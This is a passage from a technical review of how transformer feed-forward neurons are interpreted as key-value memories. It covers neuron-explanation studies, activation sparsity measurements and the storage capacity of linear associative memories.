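People find patterns in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly far more often than in random sentences, but they find them just as often in the top sentences for a random direction. A high rate of patterns therefore doesn't show that the neurons are special.

The patterns also changed with the data set. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels had a character taking out an object. Someone who saw only one of these lists could confidently describe the neuron, but each list would lead to a different description. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Across the four data sets, the annotated neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns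 on average.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that the sentences that most activate a direction can share one pattern in one data set and a different pattern in another, and it gives three causes. Each data set occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell the four data sets apart with high accuracy. Within a region, neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns, with the most sceptical reporting 0.56 per direction and the most generous 1.6.

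The same study found some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's range into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. In a single data set, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did this in all four data sets, though that is still far more than would do so in all four by chance.

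The BERT result doesn't transfer directly to feed-forward keys. BERT's 768 entries are coordinates of the residual stream, and no function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. In a feed-forward layer, ReLU does act on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align patterns with single neurons. Keys might therefore beat random directions where BERT's coordinates did not, but the 2021 experiment on keys didn't make that comparison. It also used text from one source, the situation in which the illusion arises.

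### Token detectors and positional neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) set a numerical criterion and counted the neurons that met it, instead of reading top examples. They studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero.

They looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. A neuron counted as a token detector if it met these conditions:

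- one to five tokens were enough to account for at least 95% of its activations;
- it was active at least 95% of the times that each of its detected tokens occurred;
- the detected tokens together still accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

These criteria test both sensitivity and selectivity, on weak activations as well as strong ones. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, including one in layer 10 that responds to "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". These detectors are strong evidence that some keys detect simple patterns, but they make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. The token detectors in one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, and those in all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not. Sequences of two or three tokens gave similar results.

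For more than 80% of the token detectors, the value points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. When a neuron that detects "school" is active, it adds a vector that lowers the score of "school". Voita and colleagues inferred this effect from the weights and did not test it by switching the neurons off.

Many other neurons were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, all in the first half of the network, over 70% of the neurons were dead. They may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The trigger-example method would not reveal a dead neuron, because it selects the 25 prefixes with the highest dot products even if every dot product is negative. An annotator might still find a pattern in those prefixes.

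Such counts also depend on design details. The 350-million-weight OPT model has no dead neurons and no comparable concentration on a few tokens. It applies layer normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other models apply it before.

Positional neurons are a harder case for the memory reading, because their activity depends mainly on how far into the text a token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran texts of T = 2,048 tokens through each model and computed the mutual information between a neuron being active and the token's position:

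I = (1/T) Σ_p [ r_p log(r_p / r) + (1 − r_p) log((1 − r_p) / (1 − r)) ].

Here r_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and r is the share across all positions. If the neuron is equally active at every position, each logarithm is zero, so I = 0. If it is always active at half the positions and never at the others, I = log 2, the largest possible value. The researchers counted a neuron as positional if I > 0.05.

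Some positional neurons are active only within certain ranges of positions, whether the text is Wikipedia, mathematics or computer code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons have similarly shaped ranges, shifted so that together they cover every position. The larger models have no neurons of this kind, and their positional neurons follow position less exactly. A small model trained without any position information still developed positional neurons, but not the type with repeating ranges.

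Voita and colleagues argue that neurons that respond to position don't fit the key-value memory view, because their keys match no pattern in the text and their values do not seem to give a meaningful distribution over the vocabulary. These neurons can still be described mathematically as keys and values, with keys that match position, but the claim that keys capture textual patterns does not hold for them.

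### Explanations written by language models

Human annotators can read the trigger examples of 160 keys, but not those of every key in a model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of it. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

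Huang and colleagues audited 300 descriptions from the high-scoring group. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and judge whether other texts that activated the neuron also fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50 (an F1 score of 0.56), so even these neurons were inactive on about a third of the matching text, and half of their activations fell outside the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence containing "Wednesday" and in one about the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

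The reason is that each of GPT-4's scores came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The description will nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

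Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's output, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They did this with groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, starting with the neurons whose descriptions scored highest. On most tasks these neurons changed the output no more than random ones did, and only the number neurons had somewhat more effect. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had much more effect. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for about 80% of the layer's effect.

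Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This is a strict test, because the next token has to change and one neuron adds only one of hundreds of vectors to the residual stream. A neuron that makes the right token slightly more likely would not pass. Still, these results give little reason to rely on descriptions when choosing which neurons to edit.

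Later work has revised both the descriptions and the tests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of 2,560 feed-forward neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. Descriptions written from top-activating texts passed about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This test is much easier to pass than the audit by Huang and colleagues, because any positive difference is enough. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses 40 sentences of each kind, but its prompt asks for unrelated sentences as the ones that should not activate the neuron, so a description that is too broad could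 still pass.

In the models and features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature generally captured its effect on the output less well than descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. *ADAG* (2026) therefore has a language model describe a neuron's triggers and its contributions to the output separately.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a way to describe a neuron without assuming that it responds to only one pattern. The method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. Bills and colleagues' data had marked one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. The new method gave it several, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

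The test of these descriptions included controls that the 2021 study lacked. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a text written to fit a description activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does, so 0.5 is chance. The best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 when the researchers swapped descriptions between neurons. The swapped score is above chance largely because it takes the best of five. Averaged over all five, the scores were 0.65 for the real descriptions and 0.52 for the swapped ones. The descriptions carry information about the neurons, but a typical one predicts its neuron's activity only modestly.

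*NeuronScope* (2026) also looks for several meanings per neuron but keeps the correlation score, computing it on texts that were not used to generate the explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a measure and often choose one without theoretical justification. A description's score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

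### Neurons for properties of speech

Speech allows a different test, because researchers can label the sounds in advance and then look for the neurons that respond to them. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, did this mainly with MelHuBERT, a transformer trained on 960 hours of recorded speech. They split recordings into short frames, each labelled with a speech sound, or phone. They counted a neuron as active in a frame if the absolute value of its activation was in the top 1% of its layer, or about 31 of 3,072 neurons. They matched a neuron to a phone if it was active in more than the 1% of that phone's frames expected by chance.

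To find neurons for female speakers, they selected those associated with at least 80% of the phones when women spoke, then removed any that met the same condition for men. They found neurons for male speakers the same way, and used similar comparisons for phone classes and pitch ranges.

They tested the neurons' effect in a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. Setting the male neurons to zero raised the error rate by 22.4 points for male speakers and 2.2 for female speakers. Setting the female neurons to zero raised it by 18.6 points for female speakers and 4.1 for male speakers. Since each group mattered mostly for its own speakers, general damage to the network cannot explain the result.

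In another test, Lin and colleagues removed about 80% of MelHuBERT's feed-forward neurons and trained the rest further. Keeping the neurons associated with phones, gender and pitch preserved more performance on phone recognition, speaker identification and pitch reconstruction than keeping those with the largest weights.

These experiments give better evidence of effect than the trigger examples do, but for groups of neurons rather than single keys. The condition for sensitivity is weak, since a neuron active in 2% of a phone's frames would qualify. The groups also overlap, especially those for gender and pitch, which are related in human voices. The method found clear groups in most of the speech models, but it separated gender and pitch poorly in wav2vec 2.0.

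## Values and how many of them combine

A neuron's value v_i is a fixed vector in the residual stream's space. For an input x, the neuron adds f(k_i · x) v_i to the stream, where f(k_i · x) is its coefficient. The coefficient can change only the length of this addition and, with GELU, its sign, so the neuron moves the stream along the same line in every text that activates it.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that this movement favours the tokens that tend to follow the key's pattern, and they tested this with each value's ranking of tokens.

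### Ranking tokens by a value

The output matrix E holds one vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the value. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = softmax(v_i · E).

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (5, 0) for "river", (4, 4) for "bank" and (0, 5) for "money". Value A is (1, 0) and value B is (0, 1). The table gives the scores, with the probabilities after softmax in brackets.

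| Vector | "river" | "bank" | "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (0.73) | 4 (0.27) | 0 (0.005) |
| 2A | 10 (0.88) | 8 (0.12) | 0 (below 0.001) |
| B | 0 (0.005) | 4 (0.27) | 5 (0.73) |
| A + B | 5 (0.05) | 8 (0.91) | 5 (0.05) |

Doubling the coefficient of A changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking, so Geva and colleagues relied mainly on the ranking. A negative coefficient would reverse it.

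The ranking describes the effect a value would have if it went straight to the output. But later layers read the residual stream after the value is added, and they may build on it or cancel it. The method also assumes that all layers share one space, so that a direction has the same meaning in layer 3 as it does at the output matrix. Geva and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive.

### How often values match their keys

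For every neuron in their 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues took the training prefix with the highest coefficient and noted the token that followed it. They checked whether the neuron's value ranked that token first. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%, or about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The vocabulary has about 270,000 tokens, so a token drawn at random would match about 0.0004% of the time.

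The random token is a weak comparison because some tokens are far more common than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens made up 23% to 25% of English Wikipedia, depending on the model's vocabulary, so the most frequent token must account for at least 2.3%. A layer whose values all ranked that token first would match the next token of ordinary text at least 2.3% of the time without storing anything about particular patterns. Trigger examples are not ordinary text, so this is only a rough guide. A better control would pair each value with the trigger example of a different key, but Geva and colleagues do not report one.

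Examples in "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" suggest that token frequency does not explain all the matches. The paper takes the 100 values whose top token has the highest probability, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16, and compares each with its key's top 50 prefixes. For 46 of the 100 values, the top token follows at least one of the prefixes. The table shows six of these cases.

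| Layer | Neuron | Value's top token | Share of the top 50 prefixes that it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 881 | part | 92% |
| 16 | 2070 | line | 84% |
| 15 | 222 | each | 68% |
| 16 | 752 | played | 16% |
| 13 | 2601 | extratropical | 4% |
| 12 | 3186 | jail | 4% |

The 92% for "part" is strong evidence that this key and value belong together. Even the 4% for "extratropical", or two prefixes out of 50, would be very unlikely by chance because the word is so rare. But 54 of the 100 values did not have even one match in 50 prefixes, although Geva and colleagues had selected the values most likely to agree.

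The 3.5% rate also understates the link between keys and values, because the next token in a single text is only one of many that could have followed. If a pattern's most common continuation follows it 20% of the time, a value that ranks this continuation first will still fail the test four times out of five. A value may also raise a group of related tokens, as Geva and other colleagues argued in 2022, or lower the tokens that its key detects, and checking only the top token misses both effects.

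The figures therefore support the claim that values and keys in the upper layers are related more often than chance would produce, and closely for some neurons. They do not show that a typical value holds the next-token distribution of its key's pattern. Geva and colleagues write that upper-layer neurons "often" store information for predicting the next word directly, but a maximum agreement rate of 3.5% is too low to establish this.

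### Do the layers share a space?

The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 has two possible explanations. Lower-layer values may have little to do with next tokens and instead supply information that later layers use. Or they may favour particular tokens, but in a space that the output matrix does not decode correctly.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested the shared-space assumption on the stream itself. They began with the logit lens, an older method that multiplies the stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix as though the model ended there. It works reasonably well for GPT-2, but for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo, it also systematically favoured some tokens over others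 until the very end of the network.

The researchers' own method, the tuned lens, first passes the stream h at each layer through a learned matrix and shift, A h + b, and then applies the output matrix. They trained A and b separately for each layer to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models they tested. A matrix trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which suggests that the space changes gradually with depth.

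These results are consistent with the second explanation but don't confirm it, because they concern the whole residual stream rather than single values. Multiplying each lower-layer value by its layer's matrix A and repeating the agreement test would help distinguish the two explanations.

Geva and colleagues reasoned that if a model only looked up values and added them together, one space shared by all layers would seem more natural. They concluded that if the space does change between layers, lookups and weighted sums in the feed-forward layers could not explain the change alone. They suggested that it may come from the interaction between feed-forward and attention layers.

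The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since adding vectors can move information from one direction to another. Suppose a neuron has key (1, 0) and value (−1, 1). If the input is the stream (2, 0), the coefficient is 2 and the neuron adds (−2, 2), which leaves (0, 2). The information in the first coordinate has moved to the second. A layer with enough such neurons could change the space without attention. Each of these neurons has a key and a value in the algebraic sense, but the value rewrites the stream and does not encode a prediction about the next token.

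### One entry or many

A feed-forward layer could work much like a dictionary lookup, which returns one entry, if one neuron had a large coefficient and the others contributed little. To test this, Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 random prefixes from the validation text, which it had not seen in training, and examined which neurons were active.

On a typical prefix, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons are active, so roughly 400 to 2,000 values enter its sum. The number fell toward layer 10, about where annotators began to find more semantic patterns than shallow ones. These counts include every active neuron regardless of the size of its coefficient, so they don't indicate whether a few neurons dominate the sum.

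The researchers therefore compared the top token of the layer's output with the top token of each value in the layer. In every layer, for at least about 68% of prefixes, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens. Because the comparison covers all 4,096 values, including those of inactive neurons, some of the remaining matches may be coincidences.

In the toy vocabulary, A ranks "river" first and B ranks "money" first, but their sum ranks "bank" first, with a probability of 0.91. Averaging the two probability distributions would leave "bank" at 0.27, behind the other two tokens at 0.37 each. A feed-forward layer adds scores instead, which multiplies the probabilities together and then rescales them to sum to one. A token that several values favour moderately can therefore beat a token that only one value favours strongly.

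A layer's top token can differ from that of every individual value even when one value dominates. If that value scores two tokens almost equally, small contributions from other neurons can reverse their order. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because hundreds of neurons are active and the top tokens differ in most cases.

Geva and colleagues also examined the cases where at least one value shared the layer's top token. The target token was a common stop word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. They suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, which then don't require combining values.

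The evidence from prefix length is stronger than the evidence from stop words. A sentence of 25 tokens has 25 prefixes, and only four of them (16%) have fewer than five tokens, so 43% looks like a real excess. Stop words are common in all text. Gupta and colleagues found that the 100 most frequent tokens make up about 40% to 45% of Wikipedia. If many values rank common words first, they will also match a layer's output by chance more often when that output is a common word.

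In a more recent test of how much of a layer's output a few neurons can reproduce, Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest coefficients in a middle layer, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with the layer's true output. The ten neurons explained 16% of the variance in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons per layer, and 24% in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The figures were the same when they also took the length of each value into account. These shares are surprisingly large for ten neurons, but most of the output comes from the others.

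A particular decision may depend on far fewer neurons than the full output does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons across the whole network left this difference almost unchanged. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it.

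Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. But the other neurons still added their average contributions, and the test measured only the difference between two scores in short template sentences. This does not contradict Ye and colleagues' result, because thousands of neurons can shape a layer's output while only a few affect the choice between "is" and "are".

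### Activation sparsity in newer models

The share of active neurons varies widely between models. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted non-zero coefficients in T5, a Google model that uses ReLU. Before training, about half the coefficients were positive, as expected from random weights. After training, the average across layers was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. Different tokens activated different neurons. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than one token in ten, but every neuron was active on at least one of the roughly 400,000 tokens tested.

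Sparse activity is weak evidence that the keys detect meaningful patterns, although it fits the idea of a memory with specific keys, since each input matches only a small share of them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with entirely random labels, which left nothing meaningful to match, and found that fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that sparsity comes at least partly from the way training adjusts the weights.

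The activation function also affects how many values combine. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) compares models that use ReLU with models that use smoother functions, and *BitSparse* (2026) gives a figure for a recent model that squares the output of ReLU.

| Model | Activation function | Coefficients equal to zero | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer WikiText model | ReLU | 50–90% | Geva and colleagues |
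| T5-Base | ReLU | 97% | Li and colleagues |
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | 97% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H 8B | squared ReLU | 93% | *BitSparse* |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | 1% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Llama 7B | SiLU, with a gate | 0% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |

SiLU and GELU are similar smooth functions that give small negative numbers where ReLU gives exact zeros. The last two rows therefore do not mean that every neuron matters. When Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the smooth functions with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens, 94% of Falcon's coefficients and 62% of Llama's became zero. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama.

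In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied models without exact zeros and tested how many coefficients they could remove without harm. For each input, they kept just enough of the largest coefficients to make up a chosen share of the total size of all coefficients, and set the rest to zero. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy.

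| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50% (1B) | 74% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 44% (1B) | 52% (8B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47% (0.5B) | 66% (32B) |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, though not at every step, and the figure varied by task. Even at 74% zeros, Gemma 3 27B still combines about 5,600 of the 21,504 values in each layer. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, since a method adapted to each layer might remove more. But these measurements don't suggest that an ordinary feed-forward layer comes close to fetching a single entry.

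### Refinement across layers

Each feed-forward layer then adds its sum of values to the residual stream, which can confirm or change the prediction that earlier layers have built up. Geva and colleagues compared the top tokens of the stream r before a feed-forward layer, the layer's output y, and the new stream o = r + y. If r and y have the same top token, o must have it too, because each token's score in o is the sum of its scores in r and y. Otherwise, the top token of o can be that of r, that of y, or a third token.

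In the vast majority of cases, adding a feed-forward layer's output left the residual stream's top token unchanged, usually even though the layer's own output ranked a different token first. When the top token did change, it rarely became the layer's top token and was usually a third token that neither had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjecture that a layer may work as a veto, lowering the stream's top token so that another strong candidate takes its place. They did not test this by removing layers or neurons.

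Some of the stream's stability is expected. By the feed-forward layer of block 12, the stream is the sum of the token vector and 23 earlier outputs, so one more addition will often be small by comparison. Small chances of change also add up over many layers. If a top token had a 90% chance of staying on top at each of 16 layers, it would stay on top through all of them only about 19% of the time.

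Geva and colleagues checked how often the top token in the residual stream at each layer was already the model's final prediction. This was true for about a third of the prefixes in the first few layers, and the share grew rapidly from layer 10. The probability of the final token rose in a similar way. The last layer sometimes made large changes. In 100 random cases where it produced a compromise, the new word was related to the old one in 34, such as "later" becoming "earlier", and unrelated in 66, such as "people" becoming "same".

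Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Using the tuned lens, they estimated that between 60% and 80% of the top tokens in early layers had changed by the final layer. In Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. They interpret these early tokens as guesses based on word frequency that later layers refine. But the tuned lens may contribute to this result, because it is trained to match the final probabilities and so will tend to favour common tokens wherever the residual stream contains little information.

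They also found that function words and punctuation reached the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' suggestion that very common patterns need less combination.

Refinement may also help to explain why values match their keys only in the upper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much later layers' contributions changed when an earlier layer's contribution was removed from their input. Layers in the second half of the network had little influence on later computation but still mattered for the output. If a value mostly goes straight to the output, the output matrix is a reasonable way to read it. Later layers use much more of what each layer in the first half adds, so a value in the first half can matter without favouring any particular next token.

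## Linear associative memories

A feed-forward layer's output usually combines hundreds of values, so a single neuron may be too small a unit to store one memory. An older model spreads each memory over a whole matrix. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson published versions of it separately in 1972, and Kohonen called his a correlation matrix memory. The model is linear because it multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies no activation function.

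### Storing pairs in one matrix

Suppose a memory must return the vector v_1 when given the key k_1, v_2 when given k_2, and so on for n pairs. The outer product v kᵀ of a column vector v and a row vector kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is entry a of v times entry b of k. Kohonen's memory is the sum of the outer products of all the pairs:

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ.

Retrieval is one multiplication. Since (v_i k_iᵀ)k = (k_i · k) v_i,

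Wk = Σ_i (k_i · k) v_i.

This is the feed-forward formula without the function f. W stays the same size however many pairs it holds, whereas a feed-forward layer has one neuron per key.

Recall is exact if the keys are orthonormal, which means that each has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Then k_i · k_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so

W k_j = Σ_i (k_i · k_j) v_i = v_j.

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthonormal vectors, which limits this guarantee to d pairs.

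Because each pair is a separate term, one can add a pair without retraining and remove it exactly by subtracting its term (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026, *TANSAR*). Some networks use this property for short-term memory, adding outer products to a matrix as they read (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*).

### Crosstalk

Keys that overlap interfere with one another. Take k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, but their dot product is 0.6, so

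W k_1 = v_1 + 0.6 v_2 and W k_2 = 0.6 v_1 + v_2.

The unwanted part of the output, 0.6 v_2 in the first case, is called crosstalk. Whether it matters depends on how the output is used. With v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), the memory returns (1, 0.6) for k_1 instead of v_1. But if the next step picks the stored value with the highest dot product with the output, it still picks v_1, which scores 1 against 0.6 for v_2. Requiring only that the correct value score highest is called top-1 retrieval. This weaker requirement suits a language model, which also chooses from a fixed list of tokens.

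Overlap between keys also helps the memory generalise. A paraphrase of a stored question produces a vector close to the stored key, so the memory still returns most of the right value. Abdulla and colleagues attribute both this generalisation and crosstalk to correlation between keys.

### The least-squares solution

A better choice of matrix can remove crosstalk. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K (in the feed-forward formula they were rows) and the values as the columns of V. Exact recall of every pair means WK = V. The least-squares solution minimises the total squared error, Σ_i |W k_i − v_i|², and is

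W = V K⁺,

where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ. Multiplying by K gives K⁺K = I, the identity matrix, so WK = V and recall is exact. For orthonormal keys KᵀK is already the identity, and the solution reduces to Kohonen's sum.

For the two overlapping keys the result is

W = v_1 (1, −0.75) + v_2 (0, 1.25).

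The row vector now paired with v_1 is orthogonal to k_2, and the one paired with v_2 is orthogonal to k_1, so W k_1 = v_1 and W k_2 = v_2.

The correction makes the memory more sensitive to noise. Both row vectors have length 1.25, so an input error can grow by a quarter in the output. If the keys had a dot product of 0.99, the length would be about 7. The pairs are also no longer independent terms, because adding a third key would generally change the first two row vectors.

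A matrix W can exactly recall arbitrary values only if their keys are linearly independent, so there can be at most d keys, where d is the key dimension. For example, if k_3 = k_1 + k_2, then W k_3 = W k_1 + W k_2. If W recalls v_1 and v_2 exactly, it must return v_1 + v_2 for k_3, whatever the intended v_3.

Allowing small errors in the output raises this limit only a little. For the outer-product sum, Abdulla and colleagues give the bound n ≤ d(1 + ε²), where ε² is the mean squared crosstalk. The n × n table of dot products between unit-length keys has rank at most d and a diagonal that sums to n, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n to that total. The remaining entries, averaged over the keys, give ε², which is therefore at least n/d − 1. With d = 768 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 960 keys for any choice of keys.

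### Capacity when the right value only has to win

Top-1 retrieval allows far more pairs. The standard analysis assumes random keys and values with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) explains that such vectors have length close to one and pairwise dot products of order 1/√d, about 0.04 for d = 768.

In Kohonen's sum, the score of value v_j for key k_i is

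v_j · W k_i = Σ_m (v_j · v_m)(k_m · k_i).

For the right value, j = i, the term m = i is about 1. Nearly all the other terms are products of two small dot products, each with a typical size of 1/d and a random sign. There are about n of these terms, so their sum has a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such sums is about √(2 log n) times bigger, where log is the natural logarithm. So the right value stops having the highest score once √(2n log n)/d reaches 1, at d² = 2n log n.

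Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that this estimate is the exact threshold as n and d grow. If d²/(n log n) stays above 2, some matrix retrieves all n pairs with probability approaching one, but if it stays below 2, no matrix does.

Barnfield and colleagues prove impossibility by contradiction. A successful W must satisfy (v_i − v_j) · W k_i > 0 for every key i and every wrong value j. Below the threshold, they find positive weights for which the weighted sum of the matrices (v_i − v_j)k_iᵀ is zero. Adding the inequalities with the same weights then gives 0 > 0.

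Kohonen's plain sum needs four times as many matrix entries, d² > 8n log n. When d² is between 2n log n and 8n log n, it retrieves a typical pair correctly but fails on a few pairs with unlucky scores. Barnfield and colleagues fix these failures by reserving a small share of the coordinates, storing all the pairs in the others, and storing the failing pairs again in the reserved ones.

If later layers refine what a memory returns, the right value may only need to rank near the top. The same paper derives a formula for how many pairs a matrix can store while nearly every right value still ranks in the top fraction r of all candidates. For r = 1%, the limit is about 0.12d² pairs. The table applies these limits to a 768 × 768 matrix, which has about 590,000 weights.

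| Requirement | Pairs for d = 768 |
|---|---|
| Exact recall of arbitrary values | 768 |
| Right value scores highest, Kohonen's sum | about 8,200 |
| Right value scores highest, best possible matrix | about 28,700 |
| Right value in the top 1%, for nearly all keys | about 73,000 |

Only the first row is exact at this size. The others come from limits for very large d, and results at real sizes approach those limits slowly. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, d² = 2n log n − 3n log log n, which would raise the third figure to about 42,000.

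With 28,700 pairs stored by Kohonen's rule, the crosstalk in a typical output is about six times as long as the value. The correct value still scores highest in most cases, because the crosstalk is spread over hundreds of dimensions and only a small part of it lies along any other value. With this many pairs, retrieval therefore depends entirely on a later step that compares the output with a list of candidates.

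Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold with methods from statistical physics, using a variant in which each key has its own set of competing values. They also explain why the best matrix outperforms Kohonen's sum, whose correct scores vary widely. The best matrix raises the correct scores just above the highest competing scores, so it uses little capacity on pairs that would be recalled correctly anyway.

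They then limited the rank of W. A matrix of rank d/2 can store about 92% as many pairs as one of full rank, and a matrix of rank d/4 about 62%. For the limited ranks, they proved that these capacities are achievable, but their proof that no higher capacity is possible covers only the variant problem.

### Expanding the keys first

The activation function lets a feed-forward layer's 8d² weights store more pairs than d² weights can. Without it, the layer reduces to the single d × d matrix VK, where K and V are again the layer's two matrices.

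The three-neuron layer used earlier, with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), shows how. Consider the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The third is the second minus the first, so a linear map cannot assign them three arbitrary outputs. The layer's ReLU coefficients for these inputs are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2), which are linearly independent, so the second matrix can map them exactly to any three outputs. Each vector of coefficients is an activation key, and the exact-recall limit for the second matrix is the number of neurons, usually 4d, instead of d.

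Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, for top-1 retrieval, a layer with m neurons can store N input-output pairs of random unit vectors if md is at least N times a power of log N. Up to logarithmic factors, capacity then grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Their proof sketch stores N pairs (x_s, u_s) in a layer whose keys k_i are random. The value of neuron i is

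v_i = (1/m) Σ_s h(k_i · x_s) u_s,

where h is a Hermite polynomial, a standard polynomial chosen here for its averaging properties. For large m, the layer's output for an input x is then close to Σ_s (x · x_s)^q u_s, where q is the degree of h. Raising the match to a power suppresses crosstalk. An overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.22 for q = 3 and 0.006 for q = 10, while a perfect match stays at 1. The full proof uses a related but more technical construction.

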